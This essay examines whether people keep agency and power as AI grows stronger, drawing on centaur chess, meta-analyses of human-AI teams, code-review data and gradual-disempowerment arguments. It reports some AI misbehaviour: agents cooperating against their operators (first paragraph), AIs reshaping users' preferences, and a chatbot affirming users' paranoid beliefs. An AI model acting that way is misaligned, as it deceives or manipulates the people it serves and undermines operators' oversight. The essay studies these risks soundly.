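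So aligning each AI with its user does not settle how people will live together. Somebody still has to choose the fine and decide who may use the water. AIs could negotiate these rules and might do it well, but then the farmers would have no part in making them. Cooperation among AIs is also not always good for people. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reported in August 2026 that OpenAI's agents had cooperated with one another against their operators' intent.

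### People adapt to AI too

If using AI changes what people value, it may also change whether they value their own agency. Shen and colleagues reviewed more than 400 papers, most published between 2019 and January 2024, and objected that researchers often treat alignment as a fixed, one-way process. They proposed "bidirectional human-AI alignment". One direction is the usual one, building people's values into AI. The other, "aligning humans to AI", means helping people understand, criticise, work with and adapt to AI.

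Most of what the second phrase covers is closer to education, such as learning when to question an AI's answer, although it sounds as though people should adopt the machine's values. In *Human-AI Interaction Alignment*, Shen and Pataranutaporn (2025) continued the programme with a workshop on helping people to engage critically with AI as both people and AI change. However, Shen and colleagues found that most studies of collaboration assumed that the AI was less capable than the person, so those studies provide little evidence about adapting to AI that is more capable.

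People will adapt to AI whether or not anyone helps them do it well. A man might let an AI choose his holidays, then his doctor, then how he votes, and say ten years later that he likes it that way. An AI aligned with his present values would keep deciding for him, while one aligned with his earlier values would overrule him to give him back his freedom. An off switch doesn't resolve this, because he doesn't want to use it. Neth also notes that an AI might have an incentive to change people's preferences to make them easier to satisfy. *Understanding the Process of Human-AI Value Alignment* (2025) suggests making checks for changing values available for people as well as machines.

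An assistant could also hold people to values they would otherwise have outgrown. Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026), in *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms*, built a mathematical model of this at Google DeepMind. V stands for a person's values, M for her assistant's model of them, and E for the values that would serve her best in the society around her. Leaving out the influence of friends and random changes, the model is

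M(t+1) = M(t) + λ[V(t) − M(t)]

V(t+1) = V(t) + α[M(t) − V(t)] + w[E(t) − V(t)]

The assistant learns her values at rate λ. Her values move towards the assistant's picture of her at rate α, because she trusts it, and towards E at rate w, because she learns from experience. If society changes at a steady speed, these equations imply that she ends up behind it by a time of

(1/w) × (1 + α/λ)

Suppose each step is a year and w is 0.2. Without an assistant, she is five years behind. With an assistant that influences her at a rate of 0.3 but learns at 0.1, she is 20 years behind. If the assistant learns at 0.6, she is seven and a half years behind. She might not notice, because in the model people use an assistant more when it agrees with them, even if both are behind. Tomašev and colleagues call this a trust trap.

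The model shows how lock-in could happen but doesn't estimate how likely it is. The strength of the assistant's influence is an assumption, although the paper cites a randomised experiment in which writing with an opinionated language model shifted people's views. The model also treats being out of step with society as a loss, even though early opponents of slavery were out of step and right. Tomašev and colleagues acknowledge that resistance can be a moral necessity. The assistant in the model pulls people only towards their own past, never towards whatever would profit the company that made it.

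They favour assistants that adapt faster, which would reduce lock-in but would also make an assistant quicker to go along with someone who was losing interest in making decisions. To prevent that, designers would have to protect people's agency separately from their current wishes, much as the law bans people from selling their votes even if they want to. *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (2026) analyses an AI whose objective is to preserve people's ability to reach their goals. Such an AI would ask for confirmation in case a person had made a mistake, and would commit in advance to how it would respond to commands so that people could plan around it. This makes agency part of alignment from the start, but only if designers choose to include it.

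### Close integration with a misaligned AI

Working closely with AI doesn't make it aligned, and can make its faults harder to find. In the radiology case that Trivedi and colleagues describe, young radiologists trained on an AI's annotations learn to look for what it marks, while senior ones read fewer scans unaided and get worse at catching its errors. Physicians confirm its suggestions, and developers use the confirmations to train the next version. If the AI overlooks a rare kind of tumour, the hospital's records will soon list those scans as clear, and both the next model and the next generation of radiologists will learn from those records.

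The same could happen with values. Sharma and colleagues expect people to compete against teams of humans and AI before they compete against AI acting alone. If these teams are faster and cheaper, they may win even when their work expresses the AI's values more than their human members' values. A newspaper whose reporters all draft with the same slightly biased assistant could publish more than its rivals, and the bias would reach more readers as the newspaper succeeded.

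Since people can't easily check an AI that has shaped their judgement, there is a case for keeping some human judgement independent of it until developers have better evidence that it is aligned. A hospital could have some of its radiologists read every scan before they see the AI's answer. This would take more time, and their readings might be worse on average, but the hospital would still have people who could notice a tumour that the AI missed.

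## Whether people still add anything to a stronger AI

People who want to merge with AI, extend themselves with it or work as its partner all assume that a person and a strong AI together will do better than the AI alone. A radiologist who spots a tumour that the AI missed, for example, improves her hospital's results only if she does not also overrule the AI too often when it is right. Licklider and Engelbart never had to test this assumption, but chess players have been testing it since 1998.

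### What happened in chess

Garry Kasparov was world champion when he lost a match to IBM's computer Deep Blue in 1997. A year later he tried playing with computers instead of against them, hoping to produce "the highest level of chess ever played", as he wrote in *The Chess Master and the Computer* (Kasparov, 2010). He and Veselin Topalov played the first match of this kind in León, Spain, in June 1998, according to History of Information's *The First "Advanced" or "Freestyle" or "Centaur" Human & Computer Chess Event*. Each could consult a chess program and a database of millions of games. A month earlier Kasparov had beaten Topalov 4–0 without computers, but with them the two drew 3–3. The programs probably saved Topalov from mistakes that Kasparov would have punished, although there were too few games to prove it.

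In 2005, entrants in an online "freestyle" chess tournament could use any computers and any human helpers. Two American amateurs with three computers won, ahead of grandmasters who also used computers. Kasparov concluded that a weak player who worked well with computers could beat both a strong computer alone and a strong player who worked with computers less well. Such teams became known as centaurs. Advocates of human-AI teams still quote Kasparov, as in *Effective Generative AI* (2024).

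According to *Modeling the Centaur* (Shoresh, 2024), human-computer chess teams, known as centaurs, outperformed both the best people and the best machines from 2005 to 2008. The quality of their moves suggests a smaller advantage. In *Freestyle Chess Versus Computers Alone*, Kenneth Regan of the University at Buffalo used a later program, Stockfish 4, to grade 850 freestyle performances and about as many by computers playing alone in the same years. The teams took 85 of the top 100 places when he ranked the performances by how often they matched Stockfish's preferred move, but they did slightly worse than the computers when he ranked them by average size of error.

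By 2014 the programs, called engines, were much stronger. Arno Nickel directed a freestyle tournament that year and published a count of results after 18 of its 29 rounds (Nickel, 2014, *The Freestyle Battle 2014*). In 96 games against engines playing alone, the centaurs won 24, lost 13 and drew 59. If the two sides had been equally strong, the wins would have split at least this unevenly about one time in ten. The centaurs also played White more often, but correcting for that lowers their score only from 55.7 to about 54.4 per cent.

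The centaurs only tied with the engine that did best against them, a private program running on unusually powerful computers. Each side won 4 of their 30 games, and the other 22 were draws.

By then the people were contributing fairly little chess. They chose openings, managed the clock, compared programs and picked between moves that the engines rated equally. They could still make mistakes at these tasks. In one game Erdogan Günes had a winning attack, but he trusted his engines, which rated the position as a draw, and traded into an even ending. His opponent had noticed the winning move in the analysis of one of his own programs. In tests afterwards, one popular engine needed three minutes to find the move and another needed 80 minutes.

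According to a forum post by Ozymandias (2019), sponsors had paid for only one more notable tournament by mid-2019, which was held in 2017. The economist Tyler Cowen had used freestyle chess as a model for future work in a 2013 book. In Marginal Revolution's *“Centaur chess” is now run by computers* (2024), he wrote that engines had for years been too strong for the old strategy to make sense, and that a program now chose which engine to follow in a given position, which had been the centaurs' main job. Human partners therefore probably stopped helping strong engines sometime between 2014 and the early 2020s. The change is hard to date more exactly because so few tournaments were held in those years.

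People may have stopped helping because they couldn't tell when they were right. Shoresh simulated teams that paired a program that imitates human players with a superhuman engine that had learned by playing itself. In principle, the human-like moves could have improved the team's play a good deal if something had recognised the positions where they were better. A chess expert could recognise only a small fraction of those positions, and a neural network trained without any chess expertise did better.

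Ciancarini and Pareschi (2026), in *What Counts as Strategic Reasoning?*, call a person working with a stronger AI an "asymmetric error channel". As the AI improves, the person has fewer chances to correct it but can still make its decisions worse. Ciancarini and Pareschi also say that people can remain useful at a higher level by setting objectives, choosing tools and handling exceptions. That may be true elsewhere, but in chess a program already chooses the tools.

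### Experiments outside chess

Chess has fixed rules and a clear winner, so it could be a poor guide to other work. The broadest evidence on other tasks comes from *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024), which combined the results of 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. The researchers expressed the differences as Hedges' g, the gap between two average scores divided by the typical spread of scores. If scores typically spread by 10 points, a g of −0.23 means a loss of 2.3 points.

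| Comparison | Average g |
|---|---|
| Team against people alone | +0.64 |
| Team against the better of people or AI alone | −0.23 |
| The same, where people alone beat AI | +0.46 |
| The same, where AI alone beat people | −0.54 |
| The same, for choosing among fixed options | −0.27 |
| The same, for creating something open-ended | +0.19, not reliably above zero |

AI therefore helped people, but on average a person and an AI together did worse than the better of the two alone. The most relevant figure for what people add to a stronger AI is −0.54.

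Two experiments by the same researchers illustrate the difference. Both used the same interface, the same pool of participants and AI that was right 73 per cent of the time. People spotting fake hotel reviews scored 55 per cent alone and 69 per cent with the AI, which was worse than the AI alone. People identifying birds scored 81 per cent alone and 90 per cent with the AI, which was better than either alone. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at judging when to trust the AI.

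These averages mostly describe one way of working together, in which a person sees the AI's suggestion and then makes the final decision. Over 95 per cent of the human-AI systems worked this way. Only three experiments gave people and AI separate parts of the task in advance, too few to show whether that works better. Vaccaro and colleagues also had to leave out tasks that neither people nor AI could do alone, where teams might have looked better. Comparing a team with the better of the two individual scores is also a little unfair, because the better score is partly due to luck and an employer may not know beforehand whether the person or the AI will score higher.

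In October 2026, the same three researchers repeated the analysis for generative AI in *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026), using 420 papers, nearly all of them new. Teams again did better than people alone, by 0.53, and worse than the better of the person or the AI working alone, by 0.35. The second figure is based on only 171 of the 1,955 results, because most researchers still don't test the AI by itself. Teams did relatively better when people and AI had separate subtasks, but this finding was exploratory and doesn't show that dividing the work caused the improvement.

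*AutoAnalysis* is also an example of research that AI mostly carried out. The researchers set the rules in advance, and AI agents then searched 15,495 records, read the papers and extracted the numbers. People checked samples of 30 papers at each of three stages. The researchers describe this as a sanity check and say that larger independent audits are needed to measure how often the agents made mistakes.

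### When a reviewer helps

A good reviewer can make a more accurate AI's results worse, and anyone who looks only at the errors she fixes will miss this. Suppose an AI gets 50 of 1,000 cases wrong, and a reviewer catches 60 per cent of the errors but wrongly overturns 5 per cent of the correct answers. She fixes 30 cases and spoils about 47, which raises the number of errors from 50 to about 67.

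Let e be the AI's error rate, c the share of errors she catches and corrects, and w the share of correct answers she wrongly overturns. She reduces the number of errors only if

e × c > (1 − e) × w

or, rearranged,

c / w > (1 − e) / e

With an error rate of 5 per cent, the right-hand side is 19, so she has to be 19 times as likely to overturn a wrong answer as a right one, but she is only 12 times as likely. Her abilities stay the same throughout the table while the AI improves.

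| AI's errors per 1,000 | She fixes | She spoils | Errors after review | Share of correct answers she can overturn before doing harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 120 | 40 | 120 | 15% |
| 100 | 60 | 45 | 85 | 6.7% |
| 50 | 30 | 47.5 | 67.5 | 3.2% |
| 10 | 6 | 49.5 | 53.5 | 0.6% |

She becomes harmful once the AI's error rate falls below w / (c + w), which for her is 7.7 per cent. A reviewer can therefore go from helpful to harmful as the AI improves, even if she gets no worse at her job. The two experiments fit this rule. People raised the score on birds from 73 to 90 per cent, so they must have corrected at least 63 per cent of the AI's errors, and more if they spoiled any correct answers. To avoid lowering the score on hotel reviews, they needed to be at least 2.7 times as likely to overturn a wrong answer as a right one, and they fell short of that.

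The calculation treats all mistakes as equally bad. If a missed tumour is much worse than an unnecessary second scan, a reviewer who mostly catches missed tumours can be worth having even if she increases the total number of errors. In the original example, she does more good than harm if each error she fixes is more than about 1.6 times as bad as each error she introduces.

A hospital could also ask her to review only the cases where the AI is least confident. Suppose the AI flags 100 such cases, and they include 40 of its 50 errors. If she corrects 24 of those errors and changes 3 correct answers to wrong ones, 29 errors remain. Even if the flagged cases are harder and she wrongly changes 20 per cent of the correct answers among them, 38 errors remain, which is still fewer than 50. But this works only if the AI's confidence is a good guide to where it makes errors, and she would never see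 the ten errors in the cases it did not flag.

### Doctors and programmers

Doctors do not always use better advice when it is available. In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (2024), Ethan Goh and colleagues randomly assigned 50 doctors to diagnose written cases with or without GPT-4, alongside their usual reference sources. The typical doctor scored 76 per cent with GPT-4 and 74 per cent without it, a difference that could easily be due to chance. GPT-4 alone scored about 16 points higher than the doctors without it. The researchers had written careful instructions for GPT-4 when testing it alone, so the doctors may have received worse answers because they asked worse questions.

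In a second trial, *GPT-4 Assistance for Improvement of Physician Performance on Patient Care Tasks* (2025), 92 doctors decided how to manage patients' care. This time those with GPT-4 scored 6.5 points higher than those without it, but about the same as GPT-4 alone, so there was still no sign that the doctors added anything to it. The two trials are a fair test of reasoning about a written case, but not of medicine as a whole, because somebody had already examined the patient and decided what was worth writing down. GPT-4 is also an old model now, and doctors may contribute less when working with current ones.

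Software companies have gone further and changed who does the work. In June 2025 the chief technology officer of a mid-sized company asked its engineers to use AI to double their output within a year, measured in pull requests (proposed code changes that colleagues normally review). *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) tracked 802 of the company's developers from January 2024 to April 2026. By the end, each active developer was submitting 44.3 pull requests a month, up from 21.2 in early 2025, and AI had written about 90 per cent of them.

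The developers chose when to start using AI, so the researchers compared each developer's output with that developer's earlier output and with colleagues' output in the same month. Using this stricter test, they attributed a 1.46-fold increase in output to AI. They consider the company close to a best case because it did not limit spending on AI tools and had many new projects.

Earlier studies disagreed about whether AI speeds programmers up. He and colleagues cite experiments in which it made them 21 to 56 per cent faster on isolated tasks, and a study in which experienced open-source developers were 19 per cent slower. The age of the code may explain part of the difference. In their own data, AI raised output by 44 per cent in newer parts of the codebase, but by only 12 per cent in older parts, where the gain could have been due to chance. All these studies compare programmers who use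 AI with programmers who don't, so they can't show what the AI would have done alone.

The company's reviewers could not keep up:

| Measure | Before | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests with any human review | 89% | 68% |
| Pull requests on which a human reviewer commented | 39% | 21% |
| Pull requests with an automated review | 19% | 84% |

Pull requests had tripled while the number of reviewers had grown by half. As a result, the company had roughly nine times as many changes that no colleague had reviewed. Many of the remaining human reviews were approvals without comment.

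Yet developers did not have to reverse a larger share of the changes. Much of the human review may have been adding little, automated review may have made up for its loss, or the damage may take longer to appear. He and colleagues warn that many defects never lead to a reversal, and that the reversal rate doesn't measure how easy the code will be to maintain. Their results are mainly evidence against a sudden fall in quality.

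Other programmers also review AI's work lightly. *On Autopilot?* (2026) reports that developers in open-source projects closed most AI-assisted pull requests without any explicit review. Contributors who did not own the code got these changes approved faster and with less scrutiny than core members did. The pattern was reversed for changes people wrote without AI.

AI research shows a weaker version of this. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) covers public AI projects at 224 organisations. People reviewed about 80 per cent of changes that showed no trace of AI, and typically about 8 percentage points fewer of those that did. The gap disappears after weighting by contributor, so a few very productive people may account for most of it.

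Reviewers who skip checks may be acting sensibly as individuals. Checking takes a reviewer's own time, while everyone who uses the code benefits from its reliability. Hila models this as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each person gains by delegating without checking and everybody ends up with lower standards. If that is right, an employer who wants careful review has to require it and allow time for it.

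### What people can still bring

The calculation assumes that the reviewer sees the same evidence as the AI and judges it less well. But people often know something the AI does not. A patient might mention to her doctor on the way out that she stopped taking her tablets a month ago. The doctor can then overrule the AI's explanation of the patient's blood test with good reason, even if the AI is far better at reading blood tests. The doctor will catch errors caused by the missing fact without overturning many correct answers.

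This advantage is real, but it disappears for that case once someone types the fact into the patient's record. People will keep it longest where they learn things before the AI does, or where others would tell a person something they would not tell a machine.

Experts can also contribute before the AI makes a prediction. *Effective Generative AI* describes work with the Mayo Clinic on predicting which transplant patients would return to hospital. The researchers combined experts' intuition with a machine-learning algorithm, and the combination could outperform both the best experts and the best algorithm. This is a more promising use of expertise than asking doctors to approve predictions one at a time, but once doctors have helped improve the system, they may have less to do in each case.

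AI is also better at some parts of a task than others. It may write a competent funeral speech in seconds but include a story the family would rather not hear. A relative can choose the stories and leave the rest to the AI. Teams probably did better at creating things than at choosing among fixed options because people and AI can divide up the parts of creative work. Weston and Foerster base part of their case for co-improvement on such differences in skill, though they do not expect the differences to last.

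People can improve too, and a superhuman machine may be able to teach them. Ciancarini and Pareschi describe a 2025 study in which Schut and colleagues tried this with AlphaZero, a program far stronger at chess than any person. They looked inside AlphaZero for patterns that corresponded to chess concepts, then discarded concepts that already appeared in human games or seemed impossible to teach. They showed examples of the rest to four elite grandmasters, who performed better afterwards.

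Four players is a very small sample, but the result matters because they took the later test without AlphaZero's help, using what they had learned from it. This is augmentation, and it isn't evidence that a grandmaster would improve AlphaZero's play. It does suggest that people can learn to understand more than they do today. A doctor who learned from an AI in this way could catch more of its errors, but she would have to learn faster than the AI improved to remain useful as a reviewer.

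### What accuracy tests leave out

In all these experiments, the researchers decided in advance what counted as a good result. The chess players had to win, and the doctors had to match an expert's answer. This is the right way to measure accuracy, but it doesn't measure what people might add by deciding what the work is for.

Suppose an AI predicts correctly that an operation would give a man two more years of life but leave him unable to sing. Whether he should have it depends on how much singing matters to him. The AI might guess his answer more accurately than a surgeon would, and the man himself might be unsure, but the decision is still his. Even if the AI could predict with 99 per cent accuracy that he would consent, a hospital that operated without asking him would wrong him.

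Extending each person's will is therefore a more defensible aim than working as AI's equal partner. A person who supplies the goal has a role even if she doesn't make any decision more accurate, whereas an equal partner has to improve the results. Sutskever's case for merging holds up better for the same reason, because it was about keeping people involved. But supplying a goal takes much less time than doing the work, and what happens to people's pay and power if they contribute only goals is a separate problem.

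Gutoreva and colleagues give people several of these roles, including setting goals, making moral judgments and interpreting the context. They say this division of work can outperform both full automation and unplanned help from AI if people and AI complement each other enough. Their claim depends heavily on that condition, which stopped holding in chess. Their case for leaving moral judgments to people is stronger if it does not depend on better results.

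Responsibility is harder to separate from accuracy. Patients may want a doctor to answer for a diagnosis, and a court may need someone to question about it. A doctor can answer for an AI's diagnosis without having improved it, but only if she understood it well enough to explain it and could have stopped the treatment. If she has thirty seconds for each case and approves them all, she takes the blame for the AI's mistakes without a real chance to prevent them.

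## Whether people can keep power once their labour is not needed

A person who contributes only goals needs some way to get others to act on them, and most people now have several. Employers who treat staff badly lose workers, shops that sell bad food lose customers, and governments that anger enough people face strikes, tax revolts and lost elections. Much of this influence depends on people being useful. If AI could do the work of staff, soldiers and tax officials, it is unclear why anyone in charge would still have to take other people's goals into account.

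*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) makes the best-known case that people could lose their influence once their labour is not needed. AI would replace humans in many small steps, without any AI seizing power.

### How people could lose influence

Kulveit and colleagues argue that economies, cultures and states now mostly produce what people want, but that nothing guarantees this. People influence them partly through deliberate choices, such as voting and shopping, and partly because none of them can run without human work and thought. A factory has to pay enough to attract workers, and even a tyrant has to keep his soldiers content. In their view, people underrate this dependence because no one has seen a society without it.

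As AI replaces human work, companies and governments depend less on people, and people's deliberate choices have less influence on them. People without wages have less to spend, and a government that doesn't need their taxes has less reason to please them. Some companies already profit from harming people, and AI would help them do it more efficiently.

Today people can often use one system to correct another. When factories employed children, for example, newspapers reported it and parliaments banned it. Such correction would be much harder if AI ran the factories, wrote the news and drafted the laws, because owners, editors and politicians would all need the public less at the same time. Companies could also use their profits to influence the politicians who regulate them. In the end people might be unable to secure even food and shelter. In a 2025 interview with David Duvenaud, one of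 Kulveit's co-authors, Robert Wiblin said that people could lose control even if every AI obeyed its instructions exactly.

Dean Ball of OpenAI applied a similar argument to the state in *These Parchment Barriers* (2026), an essay giving his own views, not the company's. Governments have always needed soldiers and police to use force, officials to carry out decisions, and taxpayers to fund both. If enough of them refuse, the government falls. The Soviet coup of August 1991 collapsed after troops refused to storm the Russian parliament. Autonomous weapons would carry out such an order unless their designers had made them able to refuse it. AI could also do the officials' work, and taxes on data centres could replace taxes on wages.

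Ball warns that people could lose their power this way while elections continue as usual. His title comes from James Madison, who doubted that "parchment barriers" (limits on power that exist only on paper) would stop people who wanted more power.

### Whether governments look after people because they need them

Pensioners are a difficulty for the argument that people lose power once their labour is not needed. They do little paid work and have no military power, yet they have a lot of influence in most democracies. But they live among workers who expect to grow old themselves, and who are often their children. Their case shows that people can keep an income and political influence after they stop working as long as the state still depends on somebody's work, but not what would happen if everyone stopped.

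Kulveit and colleagues compare a government funded by AI to rentier states, whose governments rely largely on income from oil or other resources and so depend less on taxpayers. *Position: Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* (2026) makes the same comparison, and claims that most people in Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman live in abject poverty. This is wrong about Saudi Arabia and Oman, whose governments have spent much of their oil money on benefits and public jobs. But citizens of both countries have little say in how they are governed, so the two countries are better examples of people receiving an income without having political power.

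Norway also became rich from oil but stayed a democracy. It had strong democratic institutions before it found the oil, which suggests that timing matters. But Norwegians kept working and paying taxes, so their government still needed them. Every oil state has also needed human soldiers and officials, so these countries are only a partial test of Ball's argument.

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that Kulveit and colleagues describe a society sliding towards catastrophe with little opposition, as each loss of influence leads to further losses. Jedlička expects people to organise, resist and change course, perhaps well before AI can replace them. The mere expectation of being replaced could cause an upheaval, just as a rumour that a bank will fail can make its customers withdraw their money and bring it down.

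This is a good reason to doubt that the decline would be smooth, but resistance depends on leverage. Dockers can stop a port's trade by striking while it needs them, but not once the cranes are automated. The upheaval Jedlička describes would therefore do more for people if it came early, and he does not promise that it would end well.

The loss might also be reversible. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, call disempowerment permanent only if people have lost both their influence over civilisation's long-term course and any realistic way to get it back. Handing over decisions is not enough to make the loss permanent, because people may still be able to replace the system or change the arrangement. For example, a city that lets AI allocate its housing can take the job back as long as it still has people who know how to do it.

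### Pay after automation

Economists have studied in detail how pay would change, which is one part of the argument. They distinguish the wage from the labour share, the fraction of a country's income that goes to workers. Wages can rise while the labour share falls if the country's total income grows enough.

In *Resolving the automation paradox*, Autor and Kausik (2026) argue that automation has usually raised wages. They estimate that the falling labour share accounted for 16 per cent of the growth in US real wages between 1954 and 2019, and that further automation should raise wages in all twelve industrialised countries they studied. But they find that the effect reverses once the labour share falls far enough. Suppose output per worker is 10^(1−s), where s is the labour share, so the wage is s × 10^(1−s). As the share falls from 60 to 43 per cent, the wage rises from 1.51 to 1.60. It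 then falls to 1.26 at a share of 20 per cent and 0.45 at 5 per cent. Kulveit and colleagues reproduce a similar projection by the economists Anton Korinek and Donghyun Suh, in which wages rise as automation spreads and collapse when it is nearly complete.

The effect of AI on wages and on labour's share of income depends largely on how easily employers can replace workers with AI. Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution, σ, which is higher when replacement is easier. In the model of *Automation and Aging in General Equilibrium* (2026), more AI lowers the labour share if σ is above 1, but lowers the wage only if σ is above 1/α, where α is the share of income that goes to ordinary capital such as buildings. If α is one third, wages fall only when σ is above 3. The table shows results from a model of this kind when the amount of AI grows eightfold and everything else stays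 the same. At the start, workers and AI contribute equally, and workers receive 33 per cent of income.

| σ | Change in the wage | Labour share afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | +161% | 59% |
| 2 | +24% | 17% |
| 4 | −11% | 12% |
| 10 | −29% | 9% |

Restrepo (2025), in *We Won't be Missed*, considers the case in which computers can do all economically valuable work. He separates bottleneck work, which the economy can't grow without, from supplementary work, which it can. As computing power expands, AI takes over all the bottleneck work, and growth then comes from adding more computers. In its simplest form, total output is

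Y = A(Q + cL)

where Q is computing power, L is the number of workers, c is the computing power it would take to replace one of them, and A is how much a unit of computing power produces. Each worker earns A × c, the value of the computing power that would replace her. The labour share is cL/(Q + cL). When computers do as much as all the workers together, the share is 50 per cent. When they do 99 times as much, it is 1 per cent, and it keeps falling towards zero.

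Fortune (2026) describes the cost of replacing a worker as a low ceiling on her pay. In this equation, though, her wage stops rising but doesn't fall as computing power grows, while the income of whoever owns the computers keeps growing. She might live better than she does now and still earn almost none of the economy's total income.

Restrepo's result depends on several assumptions. Thompson, Lashkari and Maghzian (2025), in *Discussion*, say his predictions are about a world with abundant computing resources. *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* (2025) shows that workers keep a lasting share of income if computing power stops growing, or if machines can never do physical work. In an example where machines eventually can, workers keep about half of all income for a long time after AI has taken over thinking work, but have lost it by year 100. The example assumes that computing power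 grows by about 22 per cent a year. If it doubled every year, the same growth would take 29 years instead of 100.

People might also prefer to buy some services from other people. If the owners of AI always spent a tenth of their income on human nurses, teachers and musicians, workers would receive at least a tenth of that income however good the machines became. Restrepo's ceiling applies only if buyers would accept a machine instead. This preference may be the best hope for wages, since people still prefer to watch humans play chess. But it would leave workers with less leverage than they have now, because a strike by musicians, though unpleasant for the owners, would not stop their power stations or their army.

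All these models assume that people get to keep what they earn or own. A government that no longer needed its citizens might tax away their income or let somebody else take it. People without bargaining power can therefore rely on their income only if someone with power has a lasting reason to protect it.

### Ownership, votes, laws and advisers

People could live on dividends instead of wages if they owned the AI, but Kulveit and colleagues cite a reply by the AI researcher Beren Millidge, who argues that owning capital will not prevent disempowerment. There are good reasons to agree with him. Most people own very little capital, and those who own more need courts and police to protect it. Owners who can't follow what their companies do may also lose control of them. Europe's landed aristocrats owned much of the continent's wealth before industrialisation and still lost power.

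The law could require AI businesses to have human owners. *How to Count AIs* (2026) proposes corporations run by AI and owned by people, and considers the objection that AIs would then control much of the economy. It replies that the income from automation has to go somewhere, which is a reasonable argument for sending it to people. But it accepts that an AI running a company might have goals its owner doesn't share, and it relies on politics to prevent other kinds of disempowerment.

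Votes are a better safeguard than wages or shares in one respect, because people don't have to be useful or rich to vote. If AI put most voters out of work, they could vote to tax its owners. But somebody has to carry out the result. If a president ignored an election after AI had replaced the officials and soldiers, voters would depend on the AI refusing to help him. Anthropic trains Claude to refuse such help, though this training isn't yet reliable.

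People could also each have an aligned AI adviser to warn them when they were losing influence. This would help them act in time, but an adviser couldn't restore leverage they had already lost. For example, if dockers asked whether to strike after their port had automated its cranes, an honest adviser would tell them that a strike wouldn't work.

### What researchers have measured

Nobody has yet observed a society losing power this way, but researchers have begun to study what AI does to individuals. Sharma and colleagues, two of whom also co-wrote *Gradual Disempowerment*, analysed 1.5 million Claude.ai conversations from one week in December 2025. They count a person as disempowered in a situation to the extent that her beliefs about it are false, her value judgments aren't really her own, or her actions conflict with her values.

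For example, suppose a woman asks an AI about a plan to clear a forest. It could mislead her about the facts by saying the forest is only scrubland. It could pressure her into putting jobs above wildlife, against her own values. Or it could misstate her opinion when it writes her letter to the council.

The researchers could rarely see what users valued or did afterwards, so they mostly measured the potential for these harms. Claude models rated that potential in each conversation as none, mild, moderate or severe.

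| What the models looked for | Share of conversations |
|---|---|
| Severe potential to distort beliefs | 0.076% |
| Severe signs that the user was vulnerable | About 0.3% |
| Signs that a user had adopted a distorted belief | 0.048% |
| Signs that a user had acted against her own values | 0.018% |
| Moderate or severe potential of any kind, in talk about relationships and lifestyle | About 8% |
| The same, in talk about software | Under 1% |

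Severe cases made up only 0.076 per cent of conversations, but at 100 million conversations a day, that is 76,000 cases. Some users believed that people were spying on them, and the AI replied with words such as "CONFIRMED". Others sent their partners or relatives messages that the AI had written, and regretted it immediately.

Users rated potentially harmful conversations above average, even when they had apparently adopted a false belief. They gave ratings well below average when they had acted against their own values, probably because many had noticed and regretted it. Developers may therefore learn from ratings only about harms that users recognise.

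The rates are rough. Over 95 per cent of the models' ratings were within one level of a human's, but that is a lenient test on a four-level scale. A model that always answered "mild" would be within one level of everything except "severe". The researchers also saw each conversation on its own, so they probably missed people who later regretted their decisions. In a separate sample of more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated, potential harm became more common between late 2024 and late 2025. This could be because Claude changed, because different people were giving ratings, or because users had become more willing to confide in Claude.

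People who use AI every day often feel that it gives them more control over their lives. Beacock, Xu and colleagues interviewed 51 people in their homes and offices in the United States, Germany and Singapore in 2025 for *AI usage patterns are shaped by perceived gains in human agency* (2026). Most of them used chatbots daily. One, whom the researchers call Charmaine, credited AI with helping her speak better at work, win her colleagues' respect and earn more. Another, Rhonda, kept using her chatbot even though, ten hours before a meeting with investors, it failed to deliver the presentation it had promised.

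Participants mostly described gains in doing tasks, thinking clearly, managing emotions and dealing with other people. Fewer felt better able to influence institutions, and participants generally did not feel that AI helped them shape government, the labour market or the technology itself. "I can't stop it," said a German participant. This was a small, Google-funded study of enthusiastic users, and it measured what people felt, which may differ from what they could do. But it suggests that a person can gain control of her own life while feeling no more able to influence her society.

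It is also some evidence against *Memetic Capture* (2026), which argues that people may never notice losing influence over culture, because culture shapes what they want. Most of Beacock's participants were worried about AI's effects on society even though they liked using it. They could still have missed slower changes in their own tastes, which are hard to detect in an interview.

Some participants feared they were losing skills. One caught himself about to ask a chatbot to do a simple sum. Better evidence comes from medicine, where Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues studied Polish doctors who had begun using AI during some of their colonoscopies. In colonoscopies without AI, the doctors found growths that can turn into cancer in 22.4 per cent of patients, down from 28.4 per cent before they began using it, according to the 2025 study in The Lancet Gastroenterology & Hepatology. The study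 was observational, so other changes at the clinics could explain part of the fall.

People can lose a skill without losing power. Sharma and colleagues give the example of sailors who can no longer navigate by the stars but have satellite positioning. They count the loss as disempowering only if people needed the skill to understand the world or act on their values. A society that wants to be able to take decisions back from AI would also need to keep the skills for making them.

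The Anthropic Economic Index, which classifies how people use Claude, counted 52 per cent of Claude.ai conversations in November 2025 as augmentation and 45 per cent as automation. Automation was much more common among businesses that had built Claude into their own software, at 77 per cent of their use in August 2025. These figures measure how people and Claude divide the work in a single exchange, not whether anyone lost a job or a say in the result.

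This is fairly weak evidence about the power of a whole society. Even if every chatbot was honest and every user acted on their own values, people could lose power because employers might no longer need their work. Many people could also depend on chatbots for advice and still keep some power because their government needed their taxes. Individual dependence matters most if it leaves too few people able to notice that they are losing power and organise against it. More direct evidence would be the share of national income that goes to workers, how much of a government's revenue comes from wages, and how many people it would need to keep order.

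### Keeping agency after automation

Kulveit and colleagues suggest tracking AI's share of the economy, taxing the income AI produces and requiring human oversight of important decisions, but they have no evidence that these measures would be enough. Zvi Mowshowitz, who largely agrees with their description of the problem, wrote in *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI* that he knew of no good solution and that all the known options seemed horrible.

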